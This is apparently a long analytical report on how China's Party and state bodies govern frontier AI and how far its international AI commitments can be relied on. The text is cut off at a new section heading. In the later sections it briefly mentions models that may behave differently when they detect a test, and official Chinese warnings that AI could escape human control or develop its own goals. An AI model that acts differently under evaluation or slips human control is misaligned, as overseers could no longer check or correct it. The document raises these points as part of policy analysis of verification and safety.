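# How China makes and revises its rules for frontier AI, and how reliable its international AI commitments are

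## The Party and state bodies that govern AI in China

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through ministries and an internet regulator that answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Over roughly five years, these agencies have written binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. Chinese companies now build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and the Chinese government has begun making promises about AI to other states. The reliability of such a promise depends partly on who made it, whether that person or office can direct the companies concerned, and who can later overrule them.

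### Two hierarchies

China has two parallel chains of command, the state and the Party. The state has a legislature (the National People's Congress), a cabinet (the State Council, led by the premier) and the ministries. The Party has a general secretary, a Central Committee of a few hundred members and, above it, the Politburo and its Standing Committee. Senior officials usually hold posts in both. Xi Jinping is general secretary of the Party, president of the state and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces.

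The Party holds power because state bodies report directly to Party bodies and have Party committees inside them, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. The committee at the head of a ministry is called a "leading Party members group". The Politburo reviews the work of these groups every January, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. A minister who signs a rule on AI therefore also answers to the leadership as a Party official.

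The Politburo began its current term in 2022 with 24 members. Day-to-day authority rests with its Standing Committee, according to the glossary of the Center for Strategic Translation. Of the committee's seven members, Xi, Premier Li Qiang, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang matter most for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* profiles several of these leaders as of mid-2026. Cai ranks fifth and runs the Central Committee's General Office, which makes him Xi's chief of staff. Ding ranks sixth and, as executive vice premier, oversees economic planning, public finance and science policy. Two other vice premiers, He Lifeng and Zhang Guoqing, sit in the Politburo but not in its Standing Committee. He Lifeng handles finance and the trade negotiations with the United States, and Zhang handles industry.

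Asia Society interprets this division of responsibility for AI as deliberate. Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders and has not put AI under a single chain of command, so the agencies have overlapping responsibilities and check one another. If this is right, nobody below Xi can make commitments on behalf of the whole system.

### The central commissions

The central commissions are Party bodies that sit between the Politburo and the ministries. Each is chaired by a top leader and sets direction for the ministries in one field. In 2018 the Party upgraded several older "leading groups" to commissions, including those for cyberspace, foreign affairs and the economy. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* predicted that the upgrade would bring them more resources and more power within the bureaucracy. In 2023 the Party also set up a commission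 for science and technology, taking control of that field from a State Council ministry. Five central commissions are relevant to AI.

| Central commission | Chair | Link to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Affairs | Cai Qi | The Cyberspace Administration of China is its office |
| Science and Technology | Ding Xuexiang | The Ministry of Science and Technology is its office |
| National Security | Xi Jinping | No counterpart in the state |
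| Foreign Affairs | Xi Jinping | Sets direction for the foreign ministry |
| Financial and Economic Affairs | Xi Jinping, with Li Qiang as vice-chair | Vice Premier He Lifeng runs its office |

The Party has never published an official list of such bodies, so outsiders have had to piece together what they know. Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations* took the names of ten from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia, in mid-2025 and found that Xi headed five, including the one for foreign affairs. The encyclopedia's list omits the National Security Commission. A leak revealed who chairs the cyberspace commission, which sits above the main AI regulator. South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* cites three official sources as saying that Xi, who had led the commission himself, handed it to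 Cai. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* dates the reported handover to 2023.

Commissions seldom write rules. According to Sheehan, they give political direction and approval and leave regulatory detail to the agencies below them. The Jamestown Foundation adds that they have no legal means of enforcement, face no external oversight, and operate outside constitutional constraints. A commission can therefore redirect a ministry through an internal Party instruction, without any published legal act.

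On 30 June 2025 the Politburo reviewed work regulations for the Party's "decision-making, deliberative and coordinating institutions", which include the commissions. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations on decision-making, deliberation* (2025), the Politburo told these institutions to concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks, and to "avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping boundaries". South China Morning Post's *New rules to set boundaries for China’s top decision-making bodies* (2025) described the aim as clarifying responsibilities that had often been unclear.

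Analysts disagreed about what this meant for Xi. Jamestown Foundation suggested that Xi may have been tightening his control over the system and giving Cai more formal authority, or that colleagues may have been binding Xi to procedure. As evidence for the second interpretation, it noted that the official summary was unusually short and left out the customary reference to Xi as the Party's "core", an omission with only two precedents in 28 such summaries since 2022. Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, doubted that anyone was constraining Xi and thought the regulations were probably another way to get his decisions carried out.

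Later events favour Bishop's view. In December 2025 the Central Committee released revised regulations on its working bodies, a related class of Party organs. Xinhua's *CPC issues revised regulations on its working bodies* (2025) reported stricter political requirements for them. In October 2026 the Central Committee again hailed Xi as its core and credited him with "Thought on Party Building", according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The 2025 regulations are more likely to make the commissions steer AI policy in a more orderly way than to stop them steering it, and nothing in the official account suggests that they lost that power.

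### The State Council and the ministries

The State Council issues the big development plans, among them the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. Almost all the regulations on AI come from one level further down:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of AI services. It makes companies register their generative AI models and test them before release. Zhuang Rongwen has led it since 2018 and is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. For most of that time the CAC has worried about political content; over the past two years or so it has turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents as well. It is at once a Party office and a state regulator, and its legal status is unclear.
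- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), under Zheng Shanjie, is the state planning agency. It builds up computing infrastructure, leads the AI+ plan and coordinates AI policy among ministries.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with industrial uses of AI and industry standards. It co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them.
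- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), under Yin Hejun, advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds large projects. It wrote much of China's early AI policy, but since 2023 it has had little direct part in domestic regulation.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls. On 16 October 2026 it and MOST proposed to require licences for exporting the core technology of the most advanced Chinese models, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports.
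- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in AI diplomacy. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI matters inside the ministry.
- The Ministry of Public Security polices cybercrime and the network security of companies.
- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing that relates to cyber vulnerabilities.

Other governments meet the foreign ministry more often than any other Chinese body, but it is weak at home. Asia Society finds that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT, the police or the army. It relies on outside experts, especially an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing whose founding dean is Xue Lan. MOFCOM has its own tools, but the NDRC can intervene above it when a case involves strategic technology or national security. For example, the American company Meta signed a deal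 in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. MOFCOM reviewed the purchase, and then a security review led by the NDRC forced its reversal.

The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and no civilian ministry has authority over their use of AI. A science and technology commission under the military leadership runs "rapid response groups", set up in 2018, that watch for commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen and connect them to military users. Asia Society describes no way for a civilian regulator to check how the military uses what it learns from companies, so a promise about military AI would have to come from the Central Military Commission.

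### The NDRC's unannounced role

Before 2023 the NDRC had a limited role in AI policy, mostly through data centres. According to Sheehan, the release of ChatGPT alarmed the top leadership, which saw how far China had fallen behind the United States. Beijing had cracked down on its technology companies from 2020 to 2022, and it now reconsidered the balance between controlling and encouraging them. As part of this, it apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries. The choice fits the purpose because the NDRC is an economic planner with power over funding, whereas the CAC developed around censorship.

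The leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role. Sheehan does not know through what mechanism the NDRC coordinates or how well it works. He has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group of several ministries, but he cannot confirm it. Asia Society describes task forces that draw staff from other ministries and local planning offices. It also mentions a "reported" leading group on semiconductors with an office at the NDRC and a part devoted to AI, under NDRC vice-chair Huang Ru. These accounts may describe the same arrangement or different ones.

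The visible evidence is more limited but more reliable. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations, right after the CAC. According to 24 Chasa's *КМГ* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, the NDRC published an action plan for international cooperation on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, together with the state broadcaster China Media Group and other institutions. The NDRC also led the review that undid the Manus deal. This establishes that the NDRC has influence, but it is unknown whether it can settle a dispute between, say, the CAC and MIIT over a safety test.

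The NDRC also has overlapping ties to senior leaders. It is formally in Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's portfolio, but Vice Premier He Lifeng ran it until 2022, and Zheng, its current head, is He Lifeng's protégé. Both vice premiers work under Premier Li Qiang. Sheehan says he cannot tell what balance of influence these ties produce. They matter to foreign governments because He Lifeng, who has led the economic talks with Washington, has a personal network inside the agency that coordinates AI policy.

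### Who changed in 2026

In two rounds of appointments, the State Council changed some of the deputies, but none of the heads, at the agencies that deal with AI. In June, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026), Yue Xiuhu became a deputy head of the NDRC and Zhang Guangjun a vice minister of science. In September, according to Xinhua's second notice of that title (2026), Zhang Yongjun replaced Niu Yibing as a deputy director of the CAC, Yu Xiaohui became a vice minister at MIIT, and Li Chenggang, a senior negotiator with Washington, became China's international trade representative.

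The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October and confirmed the punishment of more than 30 senior figures. 162 full members attended, compared with 205 elected in 2022. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports that those expelled included Jin Zhuanglong, a former head of MIIT. Purges have cut the Central Military Commission from seven members to two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. The meeting promoted Zhang to the Politburo but filled none of the commission's vacancies. Nobody had entered the Politburo between Party congresses since 1994, according to the analyst Neil Thomas, cited in Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* (2026). Neither article mentions any change for Cai, Ding or He.

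The next Party congress will meet in the second half of 2027 and renew the leading bodies. Xi, who is 73, has no visible successor. Any of the leaders named here could hold a different post, or none, within a year or so.

### The technical bodies

A handful of organisations below the ministries do the work that requires knowing how a model behaves, but none can order a company to do anything.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the technical standards behind the CAC's rules. These standards detail how companies must test their models, but TC260 cannot punish companies that fail the tests. CNCERT, the national cybersecurity coordination centre, also works under the CAC. In September 2025 the two bodies published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a catalogue of risks that includes loss of human control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical,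 biological and nuclear weapons. TC260 now uses the catalogue to plan new standards, many of them from a recently formed working group on AI safety.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to MIIT, evaluates and certifies AI systems and hosts an industry alliance that collects safety pledges from companies. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes hard to judge from outside. Chinese testers also seem to work less closely with developers than American testers do. Asia Society sees no sign of them working closely inside AI laboratories, as the US government's testing centre does.

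The newest body, and the one foreigners most often misread, is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). China presents it as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others founded from 2023 on. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, due that November. By Sheehan's account, foreign experts told Chinese colleagues that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation, and a group of Chinese scientists and policy advisers began to press the government for one. The bureaucracy argued through late summer and autumn over who should own it. The government settled on an association of existing institutions with no single owner, and CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris.

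Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, give a longer history. A small circle of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. Foreign summits and open letters raised their standing in China, and the network of institutes gave them an opportunity to act. The two accounts are compatible, since the advocates wanted safety work and the government wanted to take part in international discussions. Singer and colleagues think the government's motive is the main reason for the state's backing.

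Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Another member, which surprised Singer and colleagues, is an MIIT centre for industrial development with little connection to AI. The body's best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. It uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that the body had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

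CnAISDA can speak for China's experts abroad and advise the government. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do, and it has no regulatory power. Many observers had expected a Chinese institute with domestic powers after the Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision system" in July 2024. CnAISDA's tie to the state is deliberately loose. It is not formally part of the government, but an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs it, and Sheehan's contacts say that it comes under the NDRC. Its statements are good evidence of what leading Chinese experts think but weak evidence of what any ministry will do.

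### How domestic instruments rank

China's agencies express their will in documents of very different weight. By formal legal force they run as follows.

| Instrument | Issued by | Legal effect on a company | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, with the heaviest penalties | Cybersecurity Law |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Binding, below a law | Network data security regulations (2024) |
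| Departmental rule | Ministry or agency of similar rank | Binding, but able to create only minor penalties of its own | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Opinion or notice | State Council or ministries | Mostly directs officials; reaches companies through them | AI+ opinions (2025) |
| Standard | Standards bodies such as TC260 | Binding if mandatory; otherwise only where a rule or regulator relies on it | Security requirements for generative AI |
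| Party document | Central Committee and its organs | None directly; binds officials as Party members | Decision of July 2024 |
| Informal guidance | Any official with power over the company | None; usually unpublished | A telephone call or a private meeting |

Most of China's AI regulation consists of ministry rules and lower-ranking documents, which sit below laws and State Council regulations. Ministries can write and amend their own rules quickly because they don't have to go to the legislature. A foreign government that wanted a Chinese safeguard to last would want it in a law or a State Council regulation.

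A document's political force can differ from its legal rank. A Party document does not legally bind companies, but it sets the goals for every ministry's next rules. Informal guidance has no legal standing, but a company has strong reason to follow it when it needs the same official's approval for its next product. Low-ranking documents can also take effect sooner than their rank suggests. MOFCOM's announcement of October 2026 only proposed new export controls and invited a month of comments, but it also required companies, with immediate effect, to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export catalogue.

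### How international commitments rank

China's promises to other states on AI also come in several forms, here from the firmest to the loosest.

1. A treaty binds the state under international law once it has consented, for important treaties by ratification in the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. China's clearest case in AI is the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025. States signed the agreement in 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ* (2026), a separate report from the Shanghai conference.
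2. A joint text is a declaration in words that all sides have accepted. It carries political weight but no legal duty. The Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which China, the United States and others endorsed in Britain in November 2023, belongs here.
3. With separate readouts, each government publishes its own summary of a meeting and chooses its own words. Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that understanding rests on readouts. In mid-2026 Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.
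4. An oral understanding exists only in what the participants later say about it, and they may differ.
5. A company pledge comes from firms and not from the state. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through CAICT's alliance. DeepSeek was among them, and was missing when the pledge came round again in July 2025.

The US-China talks in New York in September 2026 show how much can depend on the lower forms. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, and that Washington had proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of national security incidents. The first Chinese account, Global Times' *China, US hold economic and trade talks in New York*, included one sentence on AI from the official summary and did not mention a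 mechanism. Four days later, a MOFCOM spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) said that the first dialogue had already taken place as part of the trade consultations, but did not mention notification.

The only one of these forms that applies directly to a Chinese laboratory is a pledge the laboratory itself signs. A domestic body has to turn any other promise into one of the instruments in the table above. For example, the CAC cannot enforce a sentence in a readout until someone with authority over the CAC tells it to write a rule.

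## Views on whether China's AI commitments can be relied on

A promise made at a summit can fail because the leaders never meant to keep it, because they change their minds later, or because they have no office able to carry it out. People who follow the US-China talks on AI disagree about which of these failures to expect, and therefore about which promises are worth asking for. Their arguments concern both reliability, which means that the state does what it said, and durability, which means that it keeps doing so when compliance becomes more burdensome or leaders change.

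### Talk, but sign nothing

The week before the May 2026 summit, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China*, which welcomed talks with Beijing but advised against signing any formal limit on AI. R Street argues that a limit binds the side that honours it, while the other side can gain by withdrawing or by staying in and cheating, and it gives a historical example of each.

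The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and for about a decade they built their fleets within those limits. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other powers had spent years planning around the caps. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history, which the states that complied did not expect. According to R Street, South Africa and Iraq also cheated.

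R Street sees both dangers in AI, because the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it. It would settle for measures that don't slow American developers, such as voluntary norms and a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

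Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American law to make American companies more or less obey a treaty, while the Party would make sure that nobody in China did. They also argue that a general slowdown would help China catch up, since it trails in leading models and in the hardware to run them. They compare the cheating they expect with German conduct under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. They want the United States to deny China the technology unilaterally.

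The two treaties prove less than R Street claims. Battleships are easy to count and Japan left openly, so poor verification cannot explain the naval treaty's failure. That treaty was reliable for about a decade but did not last. The biological convention never had inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes it as resting on states' own commitments and voluntary exchanges of information, and credits defectors with exposing the Soviet programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it essentially a "gentleman's agreement", with weaker enforcement than the nuclear and chemical treaties. Its failure is good evidence about unchecked promises between rivals, but not about promises that the parties can check.

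It is harder to say whether anyone could verify compliance with an AI treaty. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts a comparison of missile silos and fermenters by the scholars Vaynman and Volpe. Silos are large and fixed, and other states can watch them from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. AI resembles both, because models have many uses but the data centres that train the largest ones are large and fixed. R Street considers models and research programmes but not data centres.

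R Street also sorts treaties into those that hold and those that fail, whereas *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023) treats success as a matter of degree. It points out that even the Chemical Weapons Convention has violators, and argues that an agreement that works partly can still make relations between rivals more stable. Dodge and Hochberg also assume that the United States will be the party that stays bound, although it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. They base their case about Chinese intentions on other governments' behaviour and on China's conduct in trade, and cite no AI commitment that China has broken.

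These objections do not affect R Street's advice on the present talks. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, or restrains either side's AI development. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. R Street favours such measures, so its objection is to commitments that would require a government to give something up.

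### Promises that match what Beijing already wants

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, also expects little from binding agreements, but his argument does not assume bad faith. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that each government will make its most important AI safety decisions at home, testing models and restraining companies when it thinks its own security requires this, whatever the other government does. He calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" and treats binding agreements as a bonus. In his guide to Chinese officials, he thought neither side was likely to reason "We do X because you've promised to do it too."

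If he is right, a Chinese commitment is reliable to the extent that Beijing wants the result for its own reasons. Sheehan points to China's existing domestic rules, which now cover companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents.

He still wants the two governments to talk, so that safe practices spread and each side knows what the other is doing. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. He thinks a long technical exchange often shows clearly whether the other side has thought about a risk and worked on safeguards, which helps predict what it will do. He does not ask American officials to believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously". He would refuse to loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because a government that tests its models only as a concession will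 test them badly.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, support this approach and offer as a model the Biden-Xi statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but neither made its policy depend on the other's, since each had its own reasons for that policy. American policy has since moved some way towards Sheehan's approach. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

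The argument depends on Beijing worrying about the same risks as other governments, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reported that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they "also feel the risks". Yet in September Chinese authorities published version 3.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warns that AI has shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control. A paper co-written by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also calls the behaviour of AI agents potentially "untrustworthy".

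In November, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an AI undergoing an "intelligence explosion" could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Sheehan as calling this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the article as the journal's own opinion, and that the article does not call for slowing down. These texts make it plausible that Beijing will test for dangerous capabilities in its own interest, but they are much weaker evidence that it would hold back a model that a competitor was about to match.

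Safety in parallel helps least in that second case. In a 2026 commentary for HK01, Li Yan, an institute director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither country will pause alone, because each fears losing its position in computing, military AI and industrial standards. Mutual restraint would require each country to act because the other has promised to, which Sheehan thinks unlikely. He concedes that safety in parallel may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

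### The gap between expertise and authority

A government may also break a promise because it cannot carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the officials and scientists who know how to test frontier models tend to lack the authority to give orders, while the agencies with that authority tend to lack the technical skill. To work, an agreement would need technical evaluation, national security review, an understanding of the industrial consequences, diplomacy and a decision by top leaders, and neither government has an institution that combines them.

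The American body with the most expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others let it test their models, but it cannot license a model or block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations.

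In China, different bodies handle technical work on AI risks, regulation of companies and diplomacy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write a framework for managing frontier AI risks in 2025, but like China's other technical bodies, it cannot give companies orders. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can, but its background is in censorship. The foreign ministry, which represents China abroad, cannot direct the CAC.

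Asia Society concludes that an endorsement by two presidents creates "a channel, not a process". It blames the lack of a process for the end of the official talks that began in Geneva in 2024. It expects one or two years of work to produce a layered arrangement in which experts compare tests while security and diplomatic bodies oversee them. The first steps would be narrow and cover cyberattacks and biological misuse. Asia Society acknowledges that distrust and rivalry remain fundamental, and says bureaucracy explains why little happens even when leaders are willing.

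Some Chinese experts make a similar diagnosis, including Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) uses the same phrase for a slightly different divide, between the companies and universities that understand frontier models and the governments that must handle a crisis. Xiao proposes starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and notes that Beijing had not publicly said what it wanted from the dialogue.

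The arrangements of autumn 2026 fit this analysis. American officials had hoped for a working group with both technical expertise and authority to negotiate, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), but AI ended up as one item in the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* quotes MOFCOM as confirming that the two lead trade negotiators, He Lifeng and Bessent, would set up the AI dialogue. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that for the channel to be complete, both governments would still have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

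Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, offered a competing explanation at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, saying that the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. VOA also reports him saying that China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Accounts of the Geneva delegations also differ. MacCarthy and Schonander describe an American team of technical experts facing Chinese political officials, while Asia Society finds too little technical capacity on both sides. Sheehan's list of the Chinese delegation includes the CAC, MIIT and MOST, so at least some of China's regulators attended.

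Asia Society also treats the lack of a single powerful evaluator of frontier models as a cause, but it may simply be a result of Beijing not yet having made one a priority. By Asia Society's own account, Xi has deliberately kept responsibility for AI divided, and a leadership that wanted such an evaluator could probably create one.

The right response to a broken commitment depends on whether China was unwilling or unable to keep it. If a Chinese ministry fails to report an incident because no company had to tell it, sanctions for cheating would not address the cause. But the US government might not be able to tell which kind of failure had occurred.

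### Checks in place of trust

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, wants a treaty despite the distrust between the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the two countries, with limits on the scale of training and checks on AI chips. They assume that each government will suspect the other of hiding chips, so each must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. They think this is practical because frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips. If they are right, inspectors would have something to count, contrary to R Street's claim that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

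Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua in Beijing, argues for the same principle. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) rejects the advice to build trust before cooperating. Cold War rivals used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other. For AI, Dong suggests repeatable tests by third parties, tamper-evident records of what a model did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights (its trained parameters). Dong grants that a safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington little reassurance. Wagman (2026) makes a similar case in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

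MIRI and Dong agree on the principle, but MIRI wants to prove that nobody is training a more powerful model, while Dong wants to prove that the models people go on building are safe. China could therefore accept Dong's proposal in full and still reject MIRI's. Dong also objects that American safety standards also serve as industrial policy.

Both admit technical weaknesses. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability level by a factor of three each year. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters of chips unless the treaty also restricted research. Dong warns that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so a single certificate would prove little.

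The political assumption, that both governments would let inspectors in, is larger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) collects encouraging Chinese statements, including Xi's call that month for measures against loss of control and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning about "reckless competition among countries". The statements show that senior officials are willing to discuss rules, but none of the officials quoted agrees in them to foreign inspection of a Chinese laboratory or data centre.

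Verification also requires an agreed text. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that mentioned the agreement, so an inspector would have no agreed definition of a military decision or of human involvement. A treaty also needs enforcement when violations are detected. Scher and colleagues rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, on disrupting the violator's project. Those threats are more credible against a small state than against one of the two powers meant to run the agreement.

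### The official Chinese view

Chinese officials present their country as a responsible AI power and the United States as the partner that fails to follow through. When asked about AI risks in September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited China's domestic laws, policies and ethics rules, and the new version of the safety framework, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Guo also pledged support for the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

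Li gives the fullest version of the argument. Li argues that a responsible power does not use core technology as a bargaining chip, stretch the idea of national security to justify cutting supply chains, or act alone when risks cross borders. As evidence of China's conduct, Li lists the country's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, its work for a United Nations resolution on helping other countries build AI capacity, and its proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization.

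Part of China's complaint about Washington concerns existing agreements. Sonsöz's Turkish report *Çin'den ABD'ye çağrı* says Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, called on the United States to carry out what the two leaders had agreed and to stop making groundless accusations. A social media account affiliated with state television also demanded that officials implement existing agreements. The examples of agreements in The Business Times' *China media says US shares responsibility for managing AI* all concern trade, including a US$30 billion arrangement to cut tariffs.

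Independent evidence supports the charge that US policy is unstable. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and soon lifted the controls on Fable 5. MacCarthy and Schonander call the episode a setback to stable American governance of AI. Days before the Shenzhen summit in November, Washington tightened its controls on AI technology again, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the agencies of two cabinet members at Trump's side had helped to draft the measures. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, but that is a poor long-term guarantee because Trump has two years left in office. The Geneva channel had already lapsed with the change of president.

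China, like the United States, fails Li's test, because it has used controls on rare earths as leverage in the trade dispute. When the leaders met in Shenzhen, its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, and MOFCOM was threatening countermeasures. Most of the initiatives on Li's list offer help to other countries or create forums. Beijing can honour them without restraining any Chinese laboratory, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat a promise that damaged its interests.

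### The questions on which the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and five questions would settle a good part of it.

- **Do China's written rules bind?** Sheehan puts domestic action in the place of treaties, and Guo cites domestic rules as proof of responsibility. Both need the rules to change what companies do. Dodge and Hochberg expect politics to prevail over any rule in a state without the rule of law.
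- **Do Party bodies override the rules?** If they often do, a commitment written into Chinese law lasts only as long as the leadership wants it. The same power could also let the leadership close the gap between expertise and authority quickly.
- **How often does policy turn, and why?** Promises that follow Beijing's interests are durable only if those interests are stable. A change of course driven by a new fear of AI would mean something different from one driven by a slowing economy.
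- **What does the record show?** R Street, Dodge and Hochberg argue mainly from other countries and other technologies. China's own conduct on AI, and on trade, hacking, ozone and arms, is closer evidence, provided that the promise cost something to keep.
- **What can outsiders check?** If inspectors can track chips or test models without exposing secrets, R Street's main objection loses much of its force. If they cannot, MIRI's treaty has no foundation, and the governments are left with the kind of talks that R Street and Sheehan both accept.

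## How written AI rules are drafted, revised and enforced

China's written AI rules change what companies do, above all before launch, when the provider of a public chatbot has to test its model and file it with the CAC, the internet regulator. The rules are also easy to rewrite. The CAC published strict drafts of its rules on generative AI (finished in 2023) and human-like chatbots (finished in 2026), then narrowed or dropped several of the clauses in each that would have burdened AI developers most.

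### From political signal to signed rule

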